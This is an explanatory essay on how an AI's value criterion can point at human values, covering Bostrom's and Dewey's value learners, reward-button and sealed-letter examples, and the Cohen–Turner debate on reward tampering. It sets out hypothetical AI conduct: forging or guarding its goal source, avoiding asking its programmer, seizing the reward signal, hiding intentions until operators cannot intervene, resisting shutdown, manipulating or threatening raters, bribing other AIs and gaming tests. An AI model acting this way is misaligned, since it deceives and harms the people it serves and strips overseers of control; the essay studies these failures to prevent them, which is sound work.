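# Pointing an AI's value criterion at human values: physical artefacts and latent variables

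## What a value criterion is and why it needs a referent

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, a value criterion is a condition that singles out the right goal from many candidate goals. Programmers give the AI a description of the right goal, such as "whatever my customer wants" or "whatever people would choose if they thought for longer", and leave the AI to work out which goal fits, rather than writing the goal out in full. The description needs a referent, which is the thing it refers to. The referent may be a physical object or event, such as a sealed letter or a recorded answer, or part of how people think about the world, such as their idea of a good friendship.

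The roundabout method exists because writing the goal out directly looks hopeless for almost anything people care about. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a programmer who wants to use the word must define it, ultimately in mathematical operations and memory addresses. Even mundane goals are hard to define. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) took the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and asked whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it snaps on first use, or one inside a computer simulation. An AI that turns all available matter into paperclips needs an answer in every such case. Giving it a sample paperclip and asking for more like it does not help much, because someone still has to specify which similarities matter.

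### Utility functions, world-models and latent variables

A utility function, written U, is a rule that gives each possible world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds. A "possible world" is a complete way things could turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose the walker gives 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting soaked.

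Expected utility is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so the walker should leave it. The walker's beliefs about rain differ between the two cases, but the walker's values are the same.

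Those beliefs come from a world-model, an agent's internal account of what exists and how it behaves. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses the term for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and stresses that such a model need not be complete. A mathematical model of the atmosphere, for example, includes only what matters for the forecast.

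An AI can have a world-model even if nobody set out to build one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and they gave a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices. An agent that can handle longer chains of sub-goals must have a more accurate model. If an event's true probability is one half, their bound implies that an agent performing optimally on chains of 51 sub-goals has a model that is off by at most 0.1.

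A latent variable is a quantity in a world-model that the agent infers and never observes directly. For example, you might infer from short replies and a cancelled dinner that a friend is unhappy. Much of what people value is latent, including a child's happiness and a colleague's trustworthiness. The theorem from Richens and colleagues does not guarantee that a capable AI will have the same latent variables as people. It covers agents that see the whole state of their environment, and it guarantees only that they can accurately predict what happens next.

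### Dewey's and Bostrom's value learners

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) criticised reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward, a number it receives from outside. Dewey argued that because such an agent's goal is reward, which is not a human goal, the actions of a very capable one will often conflict with what people want. Dewey instead proposed the value learner, which has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for judging, from what it has seen and done, how likely each one is to be right. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares it to a person who wants to help a friend without knowing what the friend needs, and who acts on a best guess while trying to find out more.

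In slightly simplified notation, Dewey's agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | h_now, a) Σ_U U(h) P(U | h)

where h_now is the record of the agent's actions and observations so far, and h is a complete record up to the end of its life. For each way its life might go, the agent asks how good that life would be according to each utility function, and weights the answer by how probable that utility function would be in light of the whole record.

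Bostrom changed two things. Records gave way to possible worlds, since it is more natural to say what is good about a world than about a log of an AI's inputs and outputs. Bostrom also introduced the value criterion V. A utility function is a rule, and a rule is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it cannot have a probability. "U meets condition V" is a claim, and a claim can. The agent now chooses the action a that maximises

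Σ_w P(w | E, a) Σ_U U(w) P(V(U) | w)

The symbols mean the following:

- E is all the evidence the AI has when it makes the decision.
- w is a possible world, and Σ_w means that the AI adds up the results for all of them.
- P(w | E, a) is the probability that w is the actual world, given the evidence and supposing that the AI does a. The AI's world-model supplies it.
- U(w) is the number that a candidate utility function U gives to w, and Σ_U means that the AI adds up over all the candidates.
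- V(U) is the claim that U meets the value criterion, and P(V(U) | w) is the probability of that claim if w is the actual world.

The post *Value learners & wireheading* imagines a drone that has to bring you a sandwich, either at home or at your workplace. To apply the formula, suppose the drone has two candidate utility functions. U_home gives 1 to worlds in which the sandwich arrives at your home and 0 to the rest, and U_work does the same for your workplace. V(U) is the claim that U matches what you want. The drone starts out unsure which of the two does. Deliveries to your home always succeed, but 40% of those to your workplace fail at the front desk.

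In half of the probable worlds you wanted the sandwich at home, so V picks out U_home, and flying straight there scores 1. In the other half V picks out U_work, and the same flight scores 0. Flying straight to your home therefore has an expected utility of 0.5. Flying straight to the office scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Phoning you first and then going where you say scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The drone phones because that has the highest expected utility, so nobody had to program it specifically to ask what you want.

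Now look at where your wishes came in. P(w | E, a) is a prediction. It can contain excellent psychology, but only as fact about what people do and think. U(w) is the score that one candidate gives, and the pool may hold candidates of every sort, including one that counts paperclips. What makes the drone serve you is P(V(U) | w) alone. Keep its knowledge and its pool exactly as they are, replace V with "U counts paperclips", and the same formula yields a paperclip maximiser that happens to understand you very well. (Two technical conditions stand behind this. The pool must contain at least one function that represents the intended values well, and the scores of different functions must be on a common scale, or a function with huge numbers will swamp the average.)

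Bostrom points out in a note that if the description of each world w includes every fact that bears on values, P(V(U) | w) is always 1 or 0, because U either meets the criterion in that world or fails it. The AI's uncertainty about what to value is then entirely uncertainty about which world it is in, and it can reduce that uncertainty by observing the world. V needs a referent because this works only if V ties the right utility function to some fact about the world, which the AI can then look for.

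Nobody could run the formula as it stands, because it requires considering every possible world separately. Bostrom offered it as an ideal to approximate and a way to isolate the hard part. The underlying idea is now widespread. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has argued that designers should treat advanced AI as a decision-maker that is uncertain about human values, and *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) starts from that principle.

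### Petersen's two objections

Petersen found the proposal interesting but complained that it "pushes most of the problem back a step". In Petersen's view, it remains a mystery how anyone could specify a detailed criterion while keeping it largely under human control, and how the AI should update the probabilities attached to it.

The complaint seems right, though the step back from U to V does help. To write U by hand, a programmer needs a verdict on every possible world, including those nobody has thought of. To write V, the programmer needs only a description that leads to someone or something from which the AI can get those verdicts. The description can be as short as "what the customer wants", but only for a reader who already knows what a customer is and what wanting is. Programming languages have no built-in term for "want", just as they have none for "happiness".

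A sufficiently intelligent AI will probably know what its makers meant by "want", but that knowledge affects what the AI aims at only to the extent that V refers to it. In the formula, the AI's understanding of its makers is part of P(w | E, a). Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that what people formally specified could be a poor match for what they intended.

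Petersen also raised a more basic doubt about whether any agent can learn a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Agents routinely learn other goals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and came to value its queen above its knights. It learned what a queen is worth by the standard of winning, so it will still sacrifice the queen if that wins the game.

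A final goal has no further standard behind it, so revising one creates a dilemma. If an agent has a reason to revise its final goal, then the old goal fell short of some further standard, and that standard was the agent's real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, like damage from a cosmic ray, and does not count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's thesis that beliefs cannot change goals unless some other goal is already in place.

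A value learner can keep its real final goal, V, fixed while it learns. The AI might be 3% confident in one utility function and 17% confident in another, and these figures may change, but V does not. Bostrom conceded this, writing that learning changes only the AI's beliefs about its goal. Petersen is content to call this learning, provided that the goal starts out vague enough for the agent to have something to discover. For example, we can say either that Ebenezer Scrooge replaced the goal of hoarding money with the goal of spreading cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out late what that took. Under both descriptions, he arrived at a more precise version of something he had only dimly grasped.

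This answer relies heavily on V. If V is the final goal, the AI has no further standard by which to notice that V was badly chosen. Petersen suggests judging by coherence, the overall fit among an agent's beliefs and goals, but grants that an agent cannot seek coherence for its own sake. It needs some goals to start from, and these can be terrible even when they are coherent, as in the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Whether the AI has made its vague goal precise in the right way depends on what V refers to.

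### Five demands on a referent

For the value learner to do what its designers hope, the referent of V has to meet five demands.

1. It picks out something definite. Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small dark metal ball. Was the frog after a fly, or food, or any dark moving speck? Its behaviour fits all three. A criterion can be loose in the same way, fitting several referents equally well in every case its designers checked and coming apart in cases they did not.

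2. The AI can gather evidence about it. If the drone had no way to phone you or learn anything else about your plans, it would stay at even odds for good. One criterion that Bostrom considered, under the name "Hail Mary", refers to whatever some other AI elsewhere in the universe values. With no signal from that AI, the only thing to go on is a model of what such a mind might want.

3. The AI cannot make it easier to satisfy by acting on it. In the formula, the action a affects which world w comes about, and w determines which utility function meets V. The AI can therefore act on the criterion's verdict as well as on the sandwich. Suppose V refers to what you want at the moment of delivery. The drone could phone and talk you into going home, where deliveries never fail. That scores 1, against 0.8 for asking and obeying. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out conditions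 under which some kinds of agent have this incentive, and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Petersen calls the general tendency "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking: adjusting what one wants to fit what is easy to get, as with the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach were sour.

4. It stays defined when the AI's world-model changes. A criterion that someone wrote in 1800 in terms of "vital force" would have lost its referent once biologists stopped believing in any such thing. Bostrom expected a growing AI to go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions, and noted that nineteenth-century scientists listing all possible worlds would probably have left out those with curved space-time.

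5. It is what people care about. The digits of pi are definite and open to investigation, no AI can alter them, and they will survive any revolution in physics. They are also useless as a guide to human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) accuses much alignment research of failing here, by assuming that observed behaviour reveals people's values and that all users share the same ones. Its criticism extends to utility functions themselves. If no utility function can represent what people care about, then no criterion can pick the right one out of the pool, whatever it refers to. That possibility remains open, and it counts against every version of the value learner equally.

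The second and third demands are in tension because an AI usually gets evidence about a thing by interacting with it, and it can often change the things it interacts with. For example, the drone asks you where you are by phone, and it could use the same phone line to persuade you to go somewhere else.

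## Sealed letters, buttons and human answers as referents

A written instruction looks like a safer referent than a person on the phone, whom the AI might persuade to give a different answer. In Bostrom's main illustration of value learning, someone writes a description of some values on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope, and builds an AI whose final goal is to realise the values described in the envelope as fully as possible.

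The AI does not know what is written in the letter, but it can make good guesses. People are more likely to write about preventing suffering, or about returns to shareholders, than about covering every lake with plastic bags. The AI gains by finding out more, like the drone that phones before it delivers. Meanwhile, as long as it thinks the letter probably concerns human welfare, it will avoid anything drastic and irreversible, because that could destroy what the letter turns out to be about.

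Bostrom points out that if "the envelope" refers to a physical object in whatever state it happens to be, the AI may do best by overwriting the description inside with one that is easier to satisfy. For example, the new description could be that every integer should have a larger integer, which is already true. The goal therefore has to refer to the letter as it is at a particular time.

### Forging the letter, in numbers

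"The values described in the envelope" can mean at least three things:

- the text at judgement, which is whatever is on the paper when someone assesses the outcome
- the text at sealing, which is whatever was on the paper when the writer closed the envelope
- the writer's meaning, which is what the writer was trying to ask for

These agree as long as nobody touches the letter and the writer made no mistakes, so a programmer could easily miss the difference.

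Suppose the AI assigns probability 0.9 to the letter being a request for public gardens and 0.1 to it being a request for public libraries. Its pool contains three utility functions, U_gardens, U_libraries and U_integers, each on a scale from 0 to 10. With the land and money available, the AI can raise either U_gardens or U_libraries to 6, but not both. U_integers is 10 in every possible world, since every integer has a larger one. Opening the letter subtracts 0.2 from the AI's utility, while forging a new letter about integers subtracts nothing. If the AI forges the letter, it then builds nothing.

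| Action | Expected utility if V refers to the text at judgement | Expected utility if V refers to the text at sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Build gardens without looking | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Build libraries without looking | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open the letter, then build what it describes | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Forge a letter about integers | 10 | 0 |

The letter began as a request for gardens in 90% of the probable worlds and for libraries in the other 10%, but after the forgery it is about integers in all of them. If V refers to the text at judgement, it picks out U_integers in every world, and the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. If V refers to the text at sealing, it picks out U_gardens in the first group of worlds and U_libraries in the second. The AI has built neither gardens nor libraries, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.

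The two columns differ only in P(V(U) | w), the term of the value-learning formula that contains V. The AI's predictions about paper and ink are the same in both columns, and so is the score each utility function gives each world. The forger may therefore know for certain that its makers wanted gardens and still have no reason to plant any.

Locking the letter away helps only up to a point. If a failed forgery scores 0, the AI will still prefer forging to reading whenever it thinks forging has more than a 58% chance of success, because 0.58 × 10 = 5.8. A good safe might keep a weak AI below that figure. A strong AI that gets past the safe could then rest, but Bostrom expects a much worse outcome. One reason to expect this is that someone might put the old letter back, so the AI gains by guarding the forgery and keeping people away from it.

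If V refers to the text at sealing, the AI opens the letter, because reading it raises the yield of its building work from 5.4 to 6, which is worth more than the 0.2 it costs. It then leaves the letter alone, since new ink would not change what was there when the writer closed the envelope. (An AI that was already 97% sure about the gardens would expect 5.82 from building them straight away, and would not bother to look.)

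V must also specify the time of sealing in a way the AI cannot alter. Bostrom considers defining time by the movements of a particular clock, and notes that the AI could then change the time by moving the clock's hands. Choosing a date also has drawbacks, since people's wishes keep changing after it.

### Refusing to look

An AI can exploit a badly chosen criterion without physically tampering with anything. *Cake, or death!*, a blog post that works through the same formula, describes an agent that is evenly split between two goals, giving people cake and giving them death. It can produce either one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 under the matching goal. It can also ask its programmer, without penalty, which goal is right.

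Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will have to make one cake, which scores 1. If it does not ask, the two goals remain equally likely to be right under this agent's criterion, and three deaths score 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. So the agent avoids asking. The post attributes this to a badly designed P(V(U) | w), in which the probabilities change when the programmer answers, but not when the agent works out what the answer will be.

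The post's remedy is a condition on the criterion. For every action a and every utility function U, the agent must expect the same thing:

E[P(V(U)) | a] = P(V(U))

Under this condition, the agent may learn from an action which utility function is right, but it must not be able to predict which way the action will push the probabilities. If V refers to the letter's text at judgement, the criterion breaks the condition, because the probability that U_integers is right goes from 0 to 1 if the AI forges the letter. If V refers to the text at sealing, opening the letter will move the probability that U_gardens is right to either 1 or 0, but the average is still 0.9, as it is for every other action, so the criterion meets the condition.

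### Slips of the pen

The condition protects V from the AI but doesn't correct mistakes the writer made before the AI was involved. Suppose the writer wanted gardens but wrote "libraries" by mistake. An AI whose V refers to the text at sealing opens the letter, builds libraries and scores 5.8 by its own formula, although the writer gets no gardens. An honest AI whose V refers to the text at judgement would do the same.

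If V refers to what the writer meant, the letter's wording is evidence of that meaning. Suppose that out of 1,000 writers, 100 want libraries and 900 want gardens, and that one in a hundred of each group writes the wrong word. Then 99 writers who want libraries and 9 who want gardens write "libraries", so the odds are 11 to 1 that someone who wrote "libraries" wants them. Now the AI finds the writer's diary, which is full of planting plans, and judges that such a diary is 50 times as likely to come from someone who wants gardens. The odds become 50 to 11 in favour of gardens, a probability of about 82%. The diary would be irrelevant to an AI that had opened the letter and cared only about its text.

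Bostrom describes a similar proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher, called "causal validity semantics". The AI would model how its programmers learned and communicated what they did, so that it could correct their typing errors and, ideally, their deeper misconceptions. The difficulty is that V then refers to something in the writer's mind instead of ink on paper, and a programmer has to specify what that something is. Some of this specification is needed even for a letter without slips, because an AI could follow every word of it in a way the writer never intended.

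### The reward button

Fixing a date works for the letter because the writer finishes before the AI begins. But a person presses a reward button after seeing what the AI has done, so anything the AI does can affect the press used to judge it.

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from a website that explains alignment problems, describes an AI whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. A camera shows it the room, and a human observer presses a button on seeing an apricot there. The article lists four ways this can fail:

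- The AI makes a cheap fake apricot that fools the observer.
- The AI takes control of the button.
- The AI changes how the button affects its input.
- The AI takes control of the input itself.

Which of the four methods help the AI depends on what V refers to. If V refers to the number that arrives in the AI's memory, all four work. If V refers to the observer's decision to press the button, rewiring the input achieves nothing, but a plastic apricot still works. If V refers to the apricot, none of them works.

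Standard reinforcement learning uses the number, and its formula needs no V because the agent has only one thing to aim at. Petersen, summarising Bostrom, writes that the signal "in effect just is the final goal". An AI that gets its reward from camera images of a large pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs. Researchers call such behaviour wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. It also mentions a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to have grasped the object.

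A button can look like a good referent for a long time. Bostrom grants that people can physically keep a weak agent away from its reward channel, and Soares expects a highly intelligent system to behave as intended only until it gains decisive control of that channel. *Environmental goals* describes a toy environment in which this happens. During training, the programmers restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions, within which it can get reward only by producing the apricot. When they later widen the range, easier ways to get reward appear. Until then, the agent's record would be the same whether it was pursuing apricots or reward.

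*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the smarter agent to a grizzly bear that plays along with a human's games for fish, and then discovers where the fish come from. An AI that fulfils requests earns reward only when it succeeds, so it could get more by taking control of the reward signal and keeping it at the maximum. It would need electricity and spare parts to keep this going, and it would have reason to hide its intentions until the operators could no longer interfere. Removing the button after training may not help because, according to the paper, a trained agent keeps pursuing the rewards it learned to expect, even if they never arrive.

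One response is to add more signals. Petersen suggests that rewards arriving by several perceptual routes might be hard to fake all at once, and thinks evolution did roughly this with us by rewarding things like eating and mating as stand-ins for reproduction. Petersen concedes that this is less likely to work for a system that can redesign itself, since it could short-circuit the reward internally. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests making the reward function itself an agent, which would search for situations that the AI rates highly and a human would rate poorly. The paper adds that this checker would have to be more powerful, in a subtle sense, than the agent it checks. Both ideas make tampering harder, as the safe does for the letter, but V still refers to a signal, so an agent that is able to tamper will still want to.

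People could instead restrict V to button presses that they made before the AI was able to interfere, which would make the presses a kind of sealed letter. But the presses could still contain mistakes, just as a letter can contain a slip of the pen. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a person teaches an AI what a strawberry is by pressing a button whenever one is on a pedestal, but once slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A criterion that refers to the presses themselves has to count the scarf as a strawberry.

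### People as part of the artefact

Many AI systems get their verdicts from people who answer questions or rate results. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, that the agent may have an incentive to alter this program, and that designers often train it on human feedback. If V refers to the feedback, the artefact includes the person who gives it, and the AI can tamper with it by influencing that person.

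Suppose V refers to the mark out of 10 that the person who wanted gardens gives after walking round the finished ones. The AI gets a 6 for honest work. It gets an 8 if it leaves the dying hedge out of the tour and compliments the person's taste, and a 10 if it makes a credible threat. The gardens and what the person wanted from them are the same in all three cases.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that putting a human in the reward loop can give an agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Systems that work through conversation have subtler methods available. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) lists several ways in which such a system could get someone to do B when they want to do A:

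- praising them or pretending to sympathise
- making them feel guilty for preferring A
- suggesting that their friends would disapprove of A
- making them doubt their own judgement, so that they rely on the system's
- threatening to stop talking to them
- playing on their fears about A

A sealed letter has an advantage over a person as a referent because nobody has a good reason to change it, so any alteration is forgery. But an AI often should change people's minds. If a visitor scoring a garden is about to mark down a bed of bare soil, the AI ought to mention the bulbs underneath, and the score will rise because the visitor knows more. A rule against influencing the rater would forbid this as well as flattery.

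So designers need some way to tell manipulation from informing, and the line is hard to draw cleanly. *Alignment of Language Agents* looks at whether the person's response benefits the agent, and at such things as whether the person has ended up in a faulty mental state. The paper acknowledges that a broad definition may include too much. If something really is dangerous, for example, playing on someone's fears about it perhaps should not count as manipulation. Fixing the date of the person's answer does not settle the matter either, because the mark the visitor would have given before hearing about the bulbs is free from the AI's influence but still wrong.

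### Wanting a word and using it as a clue

The alternative is to treat the human signal as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. *Superintelligence 21* describes an owner who occasionally calls something the AI did "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, even by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner would use the word as evidence about its actual goal, and tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

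An AI can't learn whether an act is friendly by forcing its owner to say so. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the act is friendly, and that without pressure the owner says "friendly" after 90% of friendly acts and 10% of unfriendly ones. If the AI doesn't influence the owner and hears "friendly", the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If it instead pressures the owner into saying "friendly" every time, the word is equally likely after either kind of act, so the probability stays at 50%.

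A value learner of this kind may also do something that it does not expect its owner to call friendly, if everything it has learned suggests that the action is friendly. We would want this when the owner is mistaken, but it is alarming when the AI is mistaken.

Bostrom describes a design of this type proposed by Yudkowsky. The AI's goal is to bring about some property F, but at first it might know only that when its programmers talk about "friendliness", they are probably trying to tell it something about F. The programmers can also give it hypotheses with a high starting probability, such as "misleading the programmers is unfriendly". The AI could come to reject these hypotheses if it stopped trusting its programmers' judgement over its own.

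One participant in the reading group rejected the distinction between an AI wanting to hear a word and using the word as a clue to something else. If people teach an AI by shouting "Friendly!" at good examples, the participant argued, the shout makes something a positive example, so torturing the supervisor until they shout is a valid generalisation from the training data. Another participant replied that shouting makes something a training example but does not make it an instance of what the AI is supposed to identify. An AI whose model includes what it is supposed to identify would gain nothing by forcing someone to shout.

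The reply is correct about an AI that already has the intended V. But the objection is about how an AI could acquire that V from shouts, and it has force because the AI learns about the good thing only through the shout. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes the same argument about reward: an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and no observation can refute this.

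## Whether feedback can separate a signal from what it stands for

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent may have reason to tamper even with a reward signal that is never wrong. The argument begins with a magic box whose screen always correctly shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which of its actions make the number go up.

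In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form about where its reward comes from. Under the "distal" hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box, while under the "proximal" hypothesis, it equals the number the camera records. The terms come from a philosophical puzzle about whether a mental state represents a faraway object or the nearby stimulus that the object causes. Petersen's frog, which may be trying to catch the fly or any dark moving speck, raises a similar puzzle.

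An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, because doing so raises the number on the box. But if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every past reward perfectly.

More rewards of the same kind do not help the agent decide between the hypotheses. Suppose it starts 90% confident in the distal hypothesis and 10% confident in the proximal one. Both give probability 1 to each reward that arrives, so after a million rewards the odds are still 9 to 1. The agent needs a case in which the hypotheses disagree, and it can create one by holding a card with "1" on it between the camera and the box while the box shows 0.4. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because its reward comes through the camera. This result rules out the distal hypothesis, but no version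 of the experiment could have ruled out the proximal one.

An interviewer asked whether designers could show the agent some cards during training and tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the correction also has to reach the agent as a signal, for example from a button that cancels a reward. The hypothesis "my reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the cancel button" then fits all the data. The added clause makes the hypothesis a little more complicated, and Cohen would like someone to investigate whether many such additions could make it too complicated for the agent to give it much weight.

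For the same reason, Cohen dislikes calling this failure "specification gaming". The name suggests that designers could have avoided the problem by specifying the goal more carefully, but the magic box already specifies it perfectly.

### When the experiment is worth running

Cohen's argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
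2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will pay for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not begin by treating the distal hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. The agent's range of actions is rich enough that taking over the world is possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

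Assumptions 1 to 4 give the agent reason to run the card experiment. Assumptions 5 and 6 make the result dangerous for people.

To see how the early assumptions work together, suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.6 a day for honest work, and would get 1 a day for covering the camera with the card if the proximal hypothesis is right. It forgoes one day's reward to run the test. With 1,000 days left and 10% confidence in the proximal hypothesis, it expects a total reward of 600 from working without testing. If it tests first and then does whichever earns more reward, it expects 999 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 639, so it tests. With only five days left, it expects 3 from working and 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 from testing, so it doesn't test.

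In general, with N days ahead and probability p for the proximal hypothesis, the test is worthwhile in this example when

p > 1.5 / (N − 1)

For 1,000 days, that is about 0.15%. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore investigate even if it thinks the proximal hypothesis is very unlikely.

A chess program avoids this problem because its p is practically zero. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" is simple, while the rival hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer on it, and a process that someone could interfere with. An agent that works in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the rival hypothesis adds very little complexity.

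An agent can also escape by having a small N. Cohen suggests sealing an agent in a room with the person who rewards it, and making it care only about the reward it gets before that person leaves. Engineers would have to make sure it could not prolong the session by breaking the clock. Cohen has also worked on pessimistic agents, which judge each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. They avoid drastic new plans because some such hypothesis always predicts a bad outcome. All of these agents have less reason to exploit the ambiguity between the signal and what it stands for, but none has learned to separate the two.

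An agent that has run the test and found that the camera determines its reward has an incentive to keep control of the camera. An interviewer asked Cohen why the agent would not just set its reward to the maximum in its own memory and stop. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so it would need to prevent that too. Even then, it would use more energy, including some that people need to grow food, if doing so reduced its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

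Other AIs might not guard well against the advanced agent. Cohen argues that if they also learned their goals from reward, the advanced agent could offer to keep their rewards at the maximum forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. This is a problem for the idea of making the reward function an agent that checks the advanced one.

Because people shut down systems they catch tampering, Cohen does not expect an agent to tamper openly until it can get away with it. If so, good behaviour by weaker models is little evidence about assumptions 5 and 6. Experiments can still test the earlier part of the argument by checking whether training produces models that track the source of their reward.

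### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training usually does not produce agents that pursue reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself.

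Turner argues that during training, reward strengthens the computations a neural network performed just before the reward arrived. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the button press strengthens the computations that connect them. It doesn't strengthen any tendency to pursue the button, because the network wasn't processing information about the button.

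The robot may later discover the button and what it does. If by then it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash away. Turner thinks this is why people who know a drug would be intensely rewarding can still decide never to try it. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want to control the button, to stop anyone else from changing its goals. That would also worry its owners, but the robot would not be seeking reward.

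Turner argues that training selects for everything that accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward, so selecting for high reward need not eventually produce agents that want it. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours wanting reward, the goal and red things. Evolution selected our ancestors for genetic fitness, yet few people make fitness their aim. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would take over its reward signal, but doubts that any real training method produces something like AIXI.

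Cohen answered this objection in the Hear This Idea interview. His example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to infer each game's goal from the score, so it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and selects only on lives that people actually live. It has not had time to adapt us to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a good world-model could simulate them and train for them in advance.

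Cohen says that an agent that "just wants to win at chess" and an agent that is unshakeably convinced that reward comes from winning at chess are the same agent described in two ways. If that's right, much of the dispute is about assumption 3. Turner expects training to leave most agents firmly attached to whatever they were working on, such as trash or chess. Cohen expects this only in narrow tasks, because an agent so sure of its first guess would do badly in new situations.

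### Whether the order of learning can help

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agreed with Turner that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seekers by definition, but thought that training still could not penalise a network for tracking the feedback process. Training gives worse scores to networks that have learned the wrong thing, but an accurate model of where the feedback comes from predicts it at least as well as any alternative. Designers could penalise the AI for interfering with its circuits, but it could still manipulate the people who give the feedback.

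Turner replied that the timing of an agent's rewards may matter more than what they are given for. Suppose an AI comes to care about making diamonds before it knows that it is in training. By the time it learns about the training process, it may already get reward so reliably by pursuing its existing goals that training hardly strengthens a new interest in reward. Demski tentatively doubted this, because some theory of neural networks suggests that all the hypotheses are present from the start, in which case the order of the evidence matters little. Turner thought this argument would rule out too much, since an AI that cared about diamonds could discover the training process, switch off its own learning and keep its goal.

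Turner may be right that good timing can produce an agent with the right goal. But this concedes much of Demski's point, because the agent's goal would then depend on timing to separate the signal from what it stands for, which feedback cannot do. If an agent came to care about its reward channel early on, later rewards would not correct it.

Language models are also trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, which reverses the order Turner had in mind. In a later essay, Turner withdraws the argument that a network would be unlikely to have thoughts about reward early enough for training to strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward and may apply it to itself.

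Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser, and has specified what would refute this. A model that nobody had trained or told to maximise reward would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

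### From gaming a test to altering the reward

Much of the evidence in this dispute is called "reward hacking", a term that Turner complains covers two different things. One is gaming the test, as when a model writes the expected answers into a program instead of computing them, while the test still runs as designed. The other is tampering with the reward, as when a model changes the scoring code so that every program passes. Cohen's argument predicts tampering, but most known cases of reward hacking are gaming.

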